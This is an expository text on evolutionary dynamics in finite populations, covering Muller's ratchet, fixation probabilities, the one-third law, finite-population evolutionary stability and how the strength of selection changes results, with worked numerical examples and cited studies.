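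Another objection is that mutation rates are far above the estimated barrier. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates the barrier for baker's yeast at 5 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per functional genome per generation, and the observed rate is over 3,000 times that. The estimate depends on the parameters assumed, but every other species examined was also well above its barrier. Something else may therefore stop mutation rates from falling before drift does. The hypothesis also predicts larger genomes in small populations, but *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* (Roddy, Alvarez-Ponce and Roy, 2021) reports evidence against this. The link between population size and mutation rate looks real across very different organisms, but it is a weak basis for predicting how one mammal species will differ from another.

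Muller's ratchet is the stepwise build-up of harmful mutations in a population that reproduces without sex. It needs no competition between a better and a worse newcomer. Offspring inherit all of their parent's mutations. By chance, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may all die without leaving offspring free of new ones. The next-best group is then the best available. Without recombination, which could combine the undamaged parts of two genomes, only a rare reverse mutation can restore what the population has lost.

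In the standard model, each genome acquires u new mutations per generation on average, and each mutation cuts fitness by the same fraction d. The best group then has about N e^(−u/d) members. With u = 0.3 and d = 0.1 this is 5% of the population: five individuals at N = 100, whom bad luck can easily eliminate, and 500 at N = 10,000. (Real mutations are less tidy. In RNA viruses many are lethal, and their effects depend on one another.)

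Virologists can turn the ratchet on or off by changing how many viruses they transfer. A plaque is the clear spot that a virus's descendants leave in a layer of cells, and growing each new generation of plaques from a single old one puts the population through a severe bottleneck. *Molecular Basis for a Lack of Correlation* describes the usual result for RNA viruses: repeated bottlenecks lower average fitness, while transfers of large populations generally raise it. The accumulated damage can cause extinction. Lafond and colleagues cite an experiment in which two of 12 yeast populations with artificially raised mutation rates went extinct within 2,900 generations. But *Genomic profile of eGFP-expressing canine distemper virus that undergoes serial plaque-to-plaque transfers* describes clones of foot-and-mouth disease virus that went through up to 130 such transfers with no documented extinction,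 even though they had low fitness to begin with.

### When the population size depends on who is winning

So far N has been the same whichever type fills the population. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, drop that restriction and let births and deaths happen separately, so the total fluctuates. Their model has producers, which release a substance that helps everyone reproduce, and non-producers, which use it without making any. Yeast cells similarly release invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell. Making the substance lowers the producers' birth rate by a fraction ε, so without chance the non-producers always take over. But a population of producers grows to N_x individuals, which is more than the N_y that a population of non-producers reaches.

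If production costs nothing, the neutral benchmark applies, with the number of residents as the population size. A lone producer among non-producers therefore takes over with probability 1/N_y, and a lone non-producer among producers with probability 1/N_x. The producer has better odds because it enters a smaller population. With a small cost it keeps the better odds as long as

ε < ln(N_x/N_y)/N_y.

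For example, if N_x = 100 and N_y = 50, the limit is 1.4%. At a cost of 1%, the same approximation gives a lone producer a 1.5% chance of taking over and a lone non-producer a 1.3% chance. Producers then replace non-producers more often than the other way round, which is the opposite of the prediction without chance. A lone producer is still less likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be (1.5% against 1/50, or 2%), and a lone non-producer is still more likely to (1.3% against 1/100, or 1%).

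The effect is small in large populations. If both sizes are ten times larger, the limit drops to 0.14%. Constable and colleagues therefore expect non-producers to win in a well-mixed yeast culture. Dividing the population into many small patches with little movement between them doubles the limit, because producers' patches hold more individuals and send out more migrants. They cite an agar plate experiment in which non-producers started at 1% of the yeast and were undetectable after about 800 generations. This fits the model, but yeast cells also keep some of the benefit of their own invertase. The model leaves this out, and it would also favour producers.

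This result assumes that the cost is small enough for total numbers to settle much faster than the mix of types changes, and that newcomers are rare enough for each one to meet a resident population at its usual size. If both types start in equal numbers, the one with the higher birth rate is more likely to win and there is no reversal. Rapid movement of the organisms or of the shared substance between patches also eliminates the reversal.

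### Telling drift from selection in data

Repeated runs can show whether fitness had anything to do with a type's spread or failure to spread, but a single history cannot.

1. Run many separate populations from the same starting mix. In *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus*, for example, each of 60 virus clones founded its own lineage, which then went through 20 days of single-plaque bottlenecks. Under drift alone, the replicates scatter but their average share stays where it started. Selection moves the average.

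2. Compare the number of takeovers with the neutral benchmark and its sampling error. If a neutral type takes over with probability p, then R runs should produce Rp takeovers, with a standard error of √(Rp(1−p)). For a lone newcomer at N = 10, 100 runs should give ten takeovers with a standard error of three, so anything from about four to 16 is compatible with drift. A type that is 10% less fit would average six. It would take about 380 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

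3. Repeat the experiment at a different N. The neutral benchmark for a half-and-half start is 50% at any size. A type that is 10% less fit wins from that start 37% of the time at N = 10 but only 0.5% of the time at N = 100.

Starting from equal numbers is more efficient than starting from one newcomer, if the experiment allows it. At N = 10 it cuts the number of runs needed from about 380 to about 120. At N = 100 even six runs are informative, because a neutral type would lose all six only 1.6% of the time. With a single newcomer at N = 100, by contrast, a neutral type would fail in every one of 100 runs 37% of the time, so a complete lack of takeovers is weak evidence of harm. (In a game, relative fitness changes with the mix, so a half-and-half start tests a different part of the process from a lone newcomer.)

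Comparisons between species rely only on the third step. Population sizes are not randomly assigned to species, so generation time can confound the evidence for the drift barrier.

A harmful variant can also spread by selection if it is genetically linked to a beneficial mutation. Lafond and colleagues describe a long-running experiment with *E. coli* in which three of 12 populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher within 8,500 generations. These three then adapted faster than populations that kept the original rate. Most of the extra mutations would have been harmful, but a gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with a beneficial mutation that it causes. When an apparently worse variant takes over a large population, this kind of linkage is a more likely explanation than drift.

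## Testing whether selection favours a strategy: the one-third law and finite-population stability

"Selection favours A" can mean two things. It can mean that ρ_A exceeds 1/N, so a lone A is more likely to take over a population of B's than a neutral mutant would be. Or it can mean that ρ_A exceeds ρ_B, so a lone A is more likely to take over a population of B's than a lone B is to take over a population of A's. If mutations are rare and equally frequent in both directions, this second condition also means that A is more common in the long run.

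The two tests are easy to confuse because, as Sample and Allen note, they always agree when fitness is constant. In a game, they can disagree. With N = 10 and w = 0.1, our running game gave ρ_A = 8.4% and ρ_B = 6.8%. A fails the first test because ρ_A is below the neutral benchmark of 10%, but passes the second because ρ_A is greater than ρ_B.

The opposite can happen too. Swapping the two rows of the payoff table gives a coexistence game, in which A earns 2 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 5 against A and 1 against B. In a large population under weak selection, a lone A is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, but a lone B is more likely still (ρ_B > ρ_A).

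Recent papers still use both tests. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) derives a separate condition for each. Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, apply the first test to both types. They say that selection favours cooperation if only cooperators have a fixation probability above 1/N, and defection if only defectors do. They call the result bi-stability if neither type exceeds 1/N and instability if both do. By this standard our running game is bi-stable, even though A has the higher fixation probability.

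### The condition for beating a neutral newcomer

Under weak selection, the exact formula for ρ_A reduces to a simple inequality. Write Δᵢ for A's average payoff minus B's when there are i A's. With fitness = 1 + w × payoff and a small w, the ratio γᵢ = f_B/f_A is about 1 − wΔᵢ. Multiplying several such ratios amounts to adding up the small terms, so

γ₁γ₂⋯γₖ ≈ 1 − w(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ).

The formula for ρ_A adds up these products for k from 1 to N − 1. Δ₁ appears in all N − 1 of them, Δ₂ in N − 2, and the last one, Δ_N₋₁, only once. In general Δᵢ appears N − i times, which gives

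ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × Σ (N−i) Δᵢ.

In a two-player game, Δᵢ is the straight line ui + v from before. Substituting it and using the standard sums Σ(N−i) = N(N−1)/2 and Σ i(N−i) = N(N²−1)/6, we get

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (w/6N) × [a(N−2) + b(2N−1) − c(N+1) − d(2N−4)].

So, under weak selection, A beats a neutral newcomer if

a(N−2) + b(2N−1) > c(N+1) + d(2N−4).

When N is large, the constants hardly matter and the condition becomes

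a + 2b > c + 2d.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues first derived this condition, the one-third law, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). The name refers to a population that is one-third A. In a large population with this mix, an A earns (a + 2b)/3 on average and a B earns (c + 2d)/3. A lone A's fixation probability therefore exceeds the neutral benchmark if A's earn more than B's at that mix. In a coordination game, this is the same as x* < 1/3.

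In the running game x* is 0.4, which is above one-third, so A fails. A also fails the exact condition at every population size, because the expression in square brackets is −(N + 1). At N = 10 and w = 0.1, the approximation gives a ρ_A of 8.2%, close to the exact 8.4%. If we exchange the roles of A and B, the expression becomes 11 − 4N, which is negative from N = 3 upwards. A therefore never beats the benchmark, and B does so only in a population of two.

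A would pass if it earned 7 rather than 5 against A. Then x* would fall to 2/7 and the expression in brackets would be N − 5, so A would beat the benchmark in populations of six or more. But this is reliable only when selection is very weak. At N = 10, where the benchmark is 10%, the exact ρ_A in the modified game is 10.07% with w = 0.01 but 9.9% with w = 0.1.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics*, explain how far the law extends in a large population when w is small but Nw is not. A newcomer in a coordination game never beats 1/N if x* is above 1/3. As Nw rises, x* has to be lower and lower for the newcomer to succeed. An x* below 1/3 is therefore necessary but not sufficient. (If N goes to infinity while w stays fixed, no newcomer in a coordination game passes the test.)

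### Where the third comes from

Ohtsuki and colleagues follow a single A until its type dies out or takes over, and count whom everyone meets along the way. They start with the neutral Moran process. The population spends an average of N/j steps with j A's present, so it spends most of its time with very few. But in most of the steps with a single A, one B replaces another. Steps like this have to be left out because payoffs don't affect their outcome. With j A's present, an average of 2(N − j)/N steps change the number of A's. For N = 10, this is 1.8 with one A, 1.0 with five and 0.2 with nine.

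We next count the opponents, giving each mix this weight. An A meets A's and B's in the ratio N − 2 to 2N − 1, and a B meets them in the ratio N + 1 to 2N − 4. For N = 10, these ratios are 8 to 19 and 11 to 16. As N grows, both approach 1 to 2, so the share of opponents who are A's approaches one third.

These four numbers are also the coefficients in the exact condition above. In the running game at N = 10, an A earns an average of (8×5 + 19×1)/27, about 2.19, over the whole attempt, while a B earns (11×2 + 16×3)/27, about 2.59. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that, under weak selection, A beats the neutral benchmark if and only if its average is higher than B's. They can take the weights from the neutral process because weak selection barely changes how often the population visits each mix.

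The same reasoning explains why the second test has a different threshold. The ratio ρ_B/ρ_A is the single product γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁, which counts every mix of A's and B's once. The average mix is therefore half A's and half B's, so in a large population ρ_A exceeds ρ_B if a + b > c + d, which is the condition for A to be risk dominant. When a single B invades a population of A's, the weights favour mixes with many A's, and the threshold is two thirds A's.

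For a coordination game in a large population under weak selection, this gives:

| Position of x* | Beats the neutral benchmark | Higher fixation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 1/3 | A only | A |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | neither | A |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | neither | B |
| above 2/3 | B only | B |

The law doesn't depend much on the update rule. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, prove it for the diffusion approximation by tracing individuals' ancestry. They note earlier proofs for the Wright–Fisher process and for a broad class of models in which all individuals are interchangeable apart from their type. The law also holds for pairwise comparison and, with altered payoffs, on some networks.

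Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that the law could save much laboratory work. Measuring a fixation probability directly means repeating an invasion at least N times in a population of N individuals, since a neutral newcomer succeeds on average only once in N attempts. Measuring fitness when a third of the population is A takes one kind of experiment. However, this shows only whether A's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value of 1/N, not by how much, and it requires weak selection and a payoff difference that changes linearly with the proportion of A.

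### Why the comparison of A with B reverses at N = 4

A is risk-dominant in the running game, but in a very small population it is B that has the higher fixation probability. To first order in w, the difference is

ρ_A − ρ_B ≈ (w/2N) × [N(a+b−c−d) − 2(a−d)].

With the running game's payoffs, the expression in brackets is N − 4. Under weak selection, B is therefore ahead at N = 2 and N = 3, the two tie at N = 4, and A is ahead from N = 5. The exact Moran figures for w = 0.1 follow this closely:

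| N | Neutral benchmark | ρ_A | ρ_B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 31.4% | 32.9% |
| 4 | 25% | 23.2% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 8.4% | 6.8% |

The reversal happens because individuals don't play against themselves. In a population of three with one A, the A earns 1 and each B earns 2.5, so B leads by 1.5. With two A's, each A meets one A and one B and earns 3, while the B earns 2, so A leads by only 1. B is therefore ahead overall. If individuals did play against themselves, B would lead by 1/3 with one A and A would lead by 4/3 with two A's, so A would be ahead overall even in a population of three.

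Because individuals do not play against themselves, each A has one fewer possible partner against whom it would earn 5, and each B has one fewer against whom it would earn 3. A therefore loses more, which gives the term −2(a − d). This effect is large in a population of three but almost negligible in a population of a hundred.

The tie at N = 4 is exact under the Fermi process, where ρ_A/ρ_B = e^(β(N−4)/2) for this game at any selection strength. Under the Moran process it holds only to first order, which is why B is still slightly ahead in the table. When selection is so strong that fitness equals payoff, B stays ahead under the Moran process up to N = 7. With only a handful of competitors, it is therefore better to calculate both fixation probabilities than to rely on the risk-dominance condition a + b > c + d.

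### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

A resident type is evolutionarily stable if, roughly, selection will keep newcomers from displacing it. Under Maynard Smith and Price's original definition, B is stable against A if B earns more than A when playing against B (d > b), or if the two earn the same against B but B earns more against A (c > a). The first condition assumes that a newcomer that does badly while rare will die out, so how A would do in higher numbers does not matter.

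In a finite population, a newcomer can get through the stage at which it does badly. Nowak and colleagues therefore added a requirement about fixation. Under their definition, B is an ESS_N (an evolutionarily stable strategy for population size N) if it meets two conditions:

1. Selection opposes invasion. A lone A has lower fitness than the B's, which means that b(N−1) < c + d(N−2).
2. Selection opposes replacement. The fixation probability ρ_A is below 1/N. Under weak selection, this means that a(N−2) + b(2N−1) < c(N+1) + d(2N−4).

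In a population of two, both conditions reduce to b < c, because a lone A and a lone B meet only each other. In a large population, they become b < d and a + 2b < c + 2d, apart from ties. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2026) uses the same two conditions for populations on networks.

Mark Schaffer proposed an earlier definition of stability in finite populations in 1988. It also takes into account that nobody plays against themselves, but it compares only payoffs, not fixation probabilities. It requires that a single mutant not earn more than the residents. One can then ask how many mutants there can be before the residents stop earning more than they do.

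In the running game, A and B are both stable under all three definitions once N is at least 3, so we compare ρ_A with ρ_B to find which will be more common. A stable resident can still be replaced. B is an ESS_N at N = 10, but with w = 0.1 a lone A replaces it in 8.4% of attempts. The definition only requires A to succeed less often than a neutral newcomer would.

The definitions classify B differently in the modified game, where A earns 7 against A. B still earns more than A against a B, so it passes the original test. It also passes Schaffer's, because at N = 10 the B's earn more than the A's when there are at most three A's. But under sufficiently weak selection a lone A takes over more often than a neutral newcomer would, so B is not an ESS_N.

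They can also disagree in the other direction. In the game from Taylor and colleagues, A earns more than B at every mix in an infinite population, but B earns more at every mix in a population of 21 or fewer. A is therefore stable and B unstable under the infinite-population definition, whereas in the small population B is an ESS_N and A is not. Schaffer's definition gives the same result as Nowak and colleagues' here, because the disagreement with the infinite-population definition comes entirely from leaving out self-play.

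These problems can persist even when mutations have small effects and the population is large. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show this for a version of the snowdrift game in which each member of a group chooses how much to contribute and everyone benefits from the total. For any population size, they find benefit and cost functions for which selection opposes the invasion of a slightly different contribution but favours its fixation.

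In these games, the benefit and the cost both rise faster and faster as contributions increase. A mutant that contributes slightly more or less than the residents earns less than they do while it is rare, but its payoff relative to theirs improves as it spreads. If the difference in contributions is small enough, selection is weak whatever the population size, so the mutant's later advantage can outweigh its early disadvantage, as in the one-third law.

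Molina and Earn also fix the game and let the population grow. Even then, the contribution that selection favours can depend on the update rule. For some snowdrift games, they prove that if selection opposes invasion, it also opposes fixation under any update rule, provided that the population is large enough. But they find no general rule of thumb for how large it must be.

Fewer combinations are possible in two-player games with two types. Selection may or may not favour each of four outcomes, namely the invasion of A, the invasion of B, the fixation of A and the fixation of B. Of the 16 combinations, only eight can occur under the Moran process. Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies*, give a short proof based on the fact that A's fitness relative to B's always rises, always falls or stays constant as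 A spreads. If A is fitter both when it is rare and when it is common, it must be fitter in between, and selection must favour its fixation. If each type is less fit when rare, selection may favour the fixation of one of them or neither, but not both. Souza and colleagues also prove that only five of the eight combinations remain when N is large and w is fixed.

### Games with more than two players

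The sum Σ (N−i)Δᵢ works for any payoffs, including those from games in groups. What changes is the shortcut. For a large population, Ohtsuki and colleagues turn the sum into an integral: A beats the neutral benchmark if

∫₀¹ (1−x) [π_A(x) − π_B(x)] dx > 0.

When the payoff difference is linear in x, this integral has the same sign as the difference at x = 1/3. In group games the difference is often nonlinear, and then no single value of x gives the integral's sign for every game.

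The volunteer's dilemma shows how large the error can be. In Pires and Broom's version, individuals gather at random in many places, and those in the same place form a group. Cooperating reduces an individual's payoff by K. If a group contains at least one cooperator, every member receives V. Cooperators therefore always earn V − K, while defectors earn V only if someone in their group cooperates.

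Suppose that there are three individuals per place on average. When a third of a large population cooperates, a defector has a 63% chance of finding a volunteer, so cooperators earn more if V/K is above 2.72. But Pires and Broom derive a lower threshold, 2.20, for cooperators to beat the neutral benchmark. At a ratio of 2.5, comparing payoffs when a third of the population cooperates would suggest that selection opposes the fixation of cooperators when it favours it. The gap is much wider with ten individuals per place, where the true threshold is about 5.6 and the one-third shortcut gives 28.

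The shortcut is too pessimistic because a volunteer's advantage is greatest when volunteers are scarce and falls quickly as they spread. The integral gives the most weight to mixes with few volunteers, so measuring only at one third misses much of the initial advantage.

### When the population size fluctuates

The one-third law also assumes that N is fixed. Czuppon and Traulsen (2018), in *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, let the population size vary. In their model, both types reproduce at the same rate, and individuals also die through competition with others. The higher an individual's payoff against an opponent, the less likely it is to die in competition with that opponent.

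For games with a mixed equilibrium, they find that a rare mutant's chance of fixation is above neutral if b > d and below neutral if b < d. Increasing a raises this chance but cannot move it from below neutral to above. If this were true in general, a rare mutant in a coordination game would never have an above-neutral chance of fixation, however low x* was, because coordination games have b < d by definition.

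But their derivation assumes that all four payoffs are nearly equal and that the mixed equilibrium, x*, is close to one half. In such a coordination game, a newcomer also does worse than a neutral mutant under the one-third law. The two rules therefore agree in the cases the derivation covers, and the derivation doesn't show what happens when x* is below 1/3.

There is also some reason to think that a version of the law survives. Czuppon and Traulsen compare their results with an approximation in which the total population stays close to its equilibrium. This approximation has the same mathematical form as the equation for which Pfaffelhuber and Vogt prove the one-third law. So if selection is weak enough, the law should hold with death rates from competition in place of payoffs, so that A beats the benchmark if 1/a + 2/b is less than 1/c + 2/d. It is less clear whether the law holds when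 the total population fluctuates widely. Czuppon and Traulsen cite another study, of growing populations, that also found departures from it.

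## Setting the strength of selection

When w is small, even large payoff differences have little effect on fitness. With fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff and w = 0.01, an individual who earns 1 has a fitness of 1.00 and one who earns 3 has a fitness of 1.02. Tripling the payoff yields only 2% more offspring. In an infinite population, changing w changes only the speed of evolution. In a finite population, it also shifts the balance between selection and drift, which can change which type takes over.

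Most published formulas, including the one-third law, assume weak selection, meaning that w is close to 0. One advantage is that results become linear in the payoffs, so doubling every payoff difference doubles the gap between ρ_A and 1/N. Another is that most update rules give the same answer.

### How far the update rule stops mattering

Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, study two families of rules. One contains all pairwise comparison rules in which a function g gives the learner's chance of switching, depending on how much more the role model earns. The other contains all Moran processes in which a function f turns payoff into fitness, with f(0) = 1. For both families, they find that when Nw is much smaller than 1,

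ρ_A ≈ 1/N + κw × (N−1)[(N+1)u + 3v]/(6N),

where ui + v is again the payoff difference with i A's. The update rule enters only through κ, which is 2g′(0)/g(0) for pairwise comparison and f′(0) for the Moran process. Changing the rule is therefore equivalent to changing w. For example, suppose that learners are reluctant to switch and do so only 12% of the time when payoffs are equal, with g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(2−x)). Then κ is 1.76, so they behave like ordinary Fermi learners under selection 1.76 times as strong.

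The Fermi process and the Moran process with fitness = 1 + w × payoff both have κ = 1. In the running game at N = 10, both give a single A player a fixation probability of 9.82% when w = 0.01. At w = 0.1, the probabilities differ, at 8.1% and 8.4% respectively.

This separation comes from the terms in w². After rescaling by κ, these terms are still the same for all pairwise comparison rules, but not for Moran processes, where they also depend on the curvature of f and on the payoffs themselves, not just the differences between them. Moran processes with an exponential f are an exception and match the pairwise rules.

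Fixation times depend more on the update rule. Under every rule in both families, the first-order change in the conditional fixation time depends on the game only through u, but its dependence on N varies. For the running game at N = 10 and w = 0.1, selection shortens a successful takeover by 16% under the Fermi process and 12% under the Moran process, according to the first-order formulas. At second order, no rescaling of w makes the rules agree, even within the pairwise family.

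The result does not cover some rules. If learners barely respond to small payoff differences, as with g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x³)), then g′(0) = 0 and the linear term vanishes, so the one-third law no longer holds in general. If learners copy only those who earn more, the direction of change is never random, so there is no weak-selection limit. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the Fermi and Moran processes differ under weak selection when there are three types. They add that on networks, the update rule can determine whether selection favours cooperation.

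### Why the order of limits matters

Many results assume both weak selection and a large population. Sample and Allen show that the answer can depend on which assumption comes first. If selection weakens first, w is tiny even compared with 1/N, so the product Nw is small. If the population grows first, w is small but Nw is large. (The literature calls these the wN limit and the Nw limit.)

The two approximations for constant fitness given earlier correspond to these two orders. The fixation probability is approximately 1/N + s/2 if selection weakens first, and s (or zero for a less fit type) if the population grows first. With s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the exact fixation probability is 0.99%, close to s, while the first formula gives about half that. For a type with a 1% disadvantage in the same population, the first formula gives −0.49%, which is impossible because a probability can't be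 negative.

The two formulas agree on whether selection favours the type, but in a game the order of the limits can change the answer. If selection weakens first, a single A has a fixation probability above the neutral benchmark when a + 2b > c + 2d. If the population grows first, Sample and Allen find that, apart from borderline cases, this happens only when b > d and a + b > c + d. The fixation probability is then about (b − d)w, and otherwise it goes to zero.

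The one-third law holds only if the limit of weak selection is taken before the limit of large population size. In a coordination game, a newcomer has to spread against selection until it reaches x*N individuals, where x* is the unstable equilibrium frequency. The larger the population, the more lucky steps this takes, and if the strength of selection stays fixed, a high payoff later on cannot make up for them.

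The modified game, in which A earns 7 rather than 5 against A, satisfies the one-third law because x* is 2/7, which is less than 1/3. In the table, w stays at 0.01 under the Fermi process while the population size increases.

| N | Nw | A's fixation probability as a multiple of neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.007 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.19 |
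| 10,000 | 100 | 0.000000000004 |

Even at a selection strength of w = 0.01, the law already gives the wrong answer when N = 200. In large populations, it starts to fail when Nw reaches about 1.9, whatever the value of N. At N = 1,000, cutting w to 0.0001 brings the multiple back above 1.

The order of limits can also change the result in coexistence games. If we swap the two rows of the running game's payoff table, a lone A's fixation probability is above the benchmark when selection weakens first, but below it when the population grows first, because a + b = 5 is less than c + d = 6. A does well when rare, but the population then hovers around 40% A and is far more likely to lose its A's than its B's.

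ρ_A is greater than ρ_B if a + b > c + d, whichever limit is taken first. To determine which of two types will be more common in the long run, it is therefore safer to compare ρ_A with ρ_B than with 1/N.

### Rankings that reverse as selection strengthens

Both orderings still assume that w is small, so they may not hold under stronger selection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) reports that the ranking of two types in a two-player game does not change with w under any pairwise imitation rule, but it can change under the Moran process. In the running game at N = 5, with fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff, A has the higher fixation probability when w is below 0.30, and B does when w is above 0.30. As w rises from 0 to 1, a lone A's fitness stays at 1 while each B's rises from 1 to 2.75, and A's advantage when it is common does not grow enough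 to compensate.

With three or more types, reversals are common even under pairwise imitation. Wang and Durrett (2018), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which type 1 beats type 2, type 2 beats type 3 and type 3 beats type 1:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 earns | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 earns | −3 | 0 | 2 |
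| 3 earns | 4 | −1 | 0 |

One approach lets the population size N grow while keeping Nw constant, where w is the strength of selection. It ranks the types by the share of time the population spends at each when mutations are rare and equally likely between any two types. If Nw is small, the ranking depends on a type's total payoff against the other two minus their total payoff against it. This difference is −2 for type 1, −1 for type 2 and +3 for type 3, so type 3 is the most common.

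Type 2 overtakes type 3 when Nw reaches about 2. Under strong selection, only the type that beats the residents has a real chance of replacing them, so a type's share depends on how long it lasts before being replaced. Type 3 invades type 1 with a payoff advantage of 4, type 2 invades type 3 with an advantage of 2, and type 1 invades type 2 with an advantage of only 1. Type 2 therefore lasts longest, and the shares of types 1, 2 and 3 approach 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

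Wu and colleagues use a public goods game to show that changing the strength of selection can overturn a model's main conclusion. Groups of five form in a population of 100. Cooperators pay 1 into a pot, which is tripled and shared among all five members. Defectors pay nothing. Punishers contribute like cooperators and also pay 0.3 to fine a defector 1. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors become the most common under moderate selection.

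The payoffs probably explain this. In a large population of punishers and defectors, punishers earn more once they make up about 31%. Because this threshold is just under a third, a lone punisher among defectors is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant when selection is very weak. As selection strengthens, punishers become extremely unlikely to grow from one individual to 31% of the population. The population can still return to defection, because punishers and cooperators earn the same when there is nobody to punish. Cooperators can therefore replace punishers by drift, and defectors then exploit the cooperators.

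Wu and colleagues drew random payoffs for two-player games and raised the strength of selection from zero to see how often the ranking of types changed. At least one pair of types swapped places in over a quarter of games with three types, more than half of those with four, and almost all of those with eight. They also proved that checking only the two extremes can miss changes in the ranking. For any selection strength, there is a three-type game in which all types are equally common under both zero and infinitely strong selection, but the ranking changes at that strength.

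These frequencies should be interpreted with care because they count every swap, including those between the two rarest types, and the games people study are not random draws. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) gives another example of a reversal, in which cooperators and defectors swap ranks at a "crossing intensity" of selection in games where individuals can also decline to play. By contrast, *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) reports simulations in which all the qualitative conclusions from weak selection held as selection strengthened. Reversals are common enough to justify checking each model, but they don't justify rejecting every weak-selection result.

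### When a larger population helps the newcomer

With constant fitness, a single newcomer's fixation probability always falls as the population size N rises. The weak-selection formula suggests the same for games, but Pires and Broom (2022), in *More can be better*, find that this pattern often does not hold when selection is stronger.

In one example, a Hawk-Dove game, doves earn 5.5 against doves and 5 against hawks, while hawks earn 6 against doves and 3 against each other. At w = 1, a lone dove's chance of taking over is 45% in a population of N = 2 and falls to 23% at N = 9. It then rises to 28% at N = 20 and approaches 40% in very large populations. In a larger population the dove has more hawks to replace, but while doves are rare, hawks also meet each other more often and earn only 3 when they do.

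The turning point moves to larger populations as selection weakens, roughly in proportion to 1/w. For this game, it is at about N = 250 when w = 0.01. The rise does not appear if a modeller takes w to zero before increasing N.

Among coordination games, Pires and Broom find that a lone mutant's chance of taking over can rise with population size only in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag yields a high payoff but only with a partner. Suppose stag hunters earn 50 with each other and 1 against a hare hunter, while hare hunters earn 18 against a stag hunter and 2 against each other. At selection strength w = 1, a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over rises from 5.3% at N = 2 to 8.7% at N = 15, then falls to 3.1% at N = 100 and approaches zero as N grows further. In a population of two, the stag hunter has no other stag hunter to meet before taking over, so the payoff of 50 has no effect.

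### Is weak selection realistic?

The usual argument for weak selection, made in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), is that fitness almost certainly depends on many factors, so any one game should change it only slightly. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, extend the argument to culture, reasoning that people have so many behaviours that others may hardly notice or copy a new one. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) notes that experiments suggest people adjust their strategies with low intensity.

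Selection can also be weak when the game strongly affects fitness. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) describes this case, called δ-weak selection, in which the mutant's strategy is very similar to the residents'. It suits traits that change in small steps, such as how much to contribute to a common pot, but not a choice between two quite different strategies, as in the running example.

But selection is sometimes strong. McAvoy and colleagues cite the peppered moth in England, whose dark form spread when industrial soot made pale moths easy for predators to see, and recent heat stress in beech trees and great tits. They also cite models that reproduced people's behavior in experiments only when selection was intermediate. In their own model of individuals on simple networks, helping others can evolve at intermediate strengths under an update rule that researchers had thought unfavorable to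 it. At these strengths, drift can still establish a few helpers, which selection can then spread.

Fitness has many causes, which is a good reason to assume that w is small, but the one-third law applies only when Nw is small. If a game changes fitness by 0.1%, selection is weak in a population of 100 and strong in a population of 100,000. The argument from many causes therefore does not justify using the law for large populations.

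### Checking a conclusion across selection strengths

An exact calculation for two types takes a computer almost no time, so there is little reason to rely on the weak-selection formula alone.

1. Fix the fitness formula and compute Nw, multiplied by a typical payoff difference. If the result is well below 1, the linear formulas should work. If it is around 1 or higher, they may not. The choice of formula matters more as w rises. McAvoy and colleagues prove that only fitness = e^(w × payoff) meets a short list of conditions, one of which is that adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes nothing. Whether that condition is reasonable depends on the case.

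2. Keep N at its actual value and sweep w from near 0 to the highest plausible strength, with several values in between. Calculate ρ_A and ρ_B each time, or the long-run shares if there are more than two types.

3. Report where each verdict changes. It helps to say whether "selection favours A" means that ρ_A is above 1/N or that raising w further would increase it. Near w = 0 these are the same, but in the modified game with a large population, ρ_A starts to fall at an Nw of about 0.8 and stays above 1/N until about 1.9.

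4. Treat a conclusion that holds only near w = 0 as conditional, and state the condition. For the modified game this would be "a lone A beats a neutral newcomer if Nw is below about 1.9". For the running game at N = 10, A has a higher fixation probability than B at every strength from just above 0 to 1, so that conclusion needs no such condition.

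## Adding mutation and finding long-run frequencies

Without mutation, the population stops changing once one type has taken over. Mutation keeps reintroducing the missing types, and eventually one of them takes over. The long-run outcome is then best described by how much time the population spends at each mix of types. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, note that many biological arguments concern this long-run behaviour rather than a single fixation.

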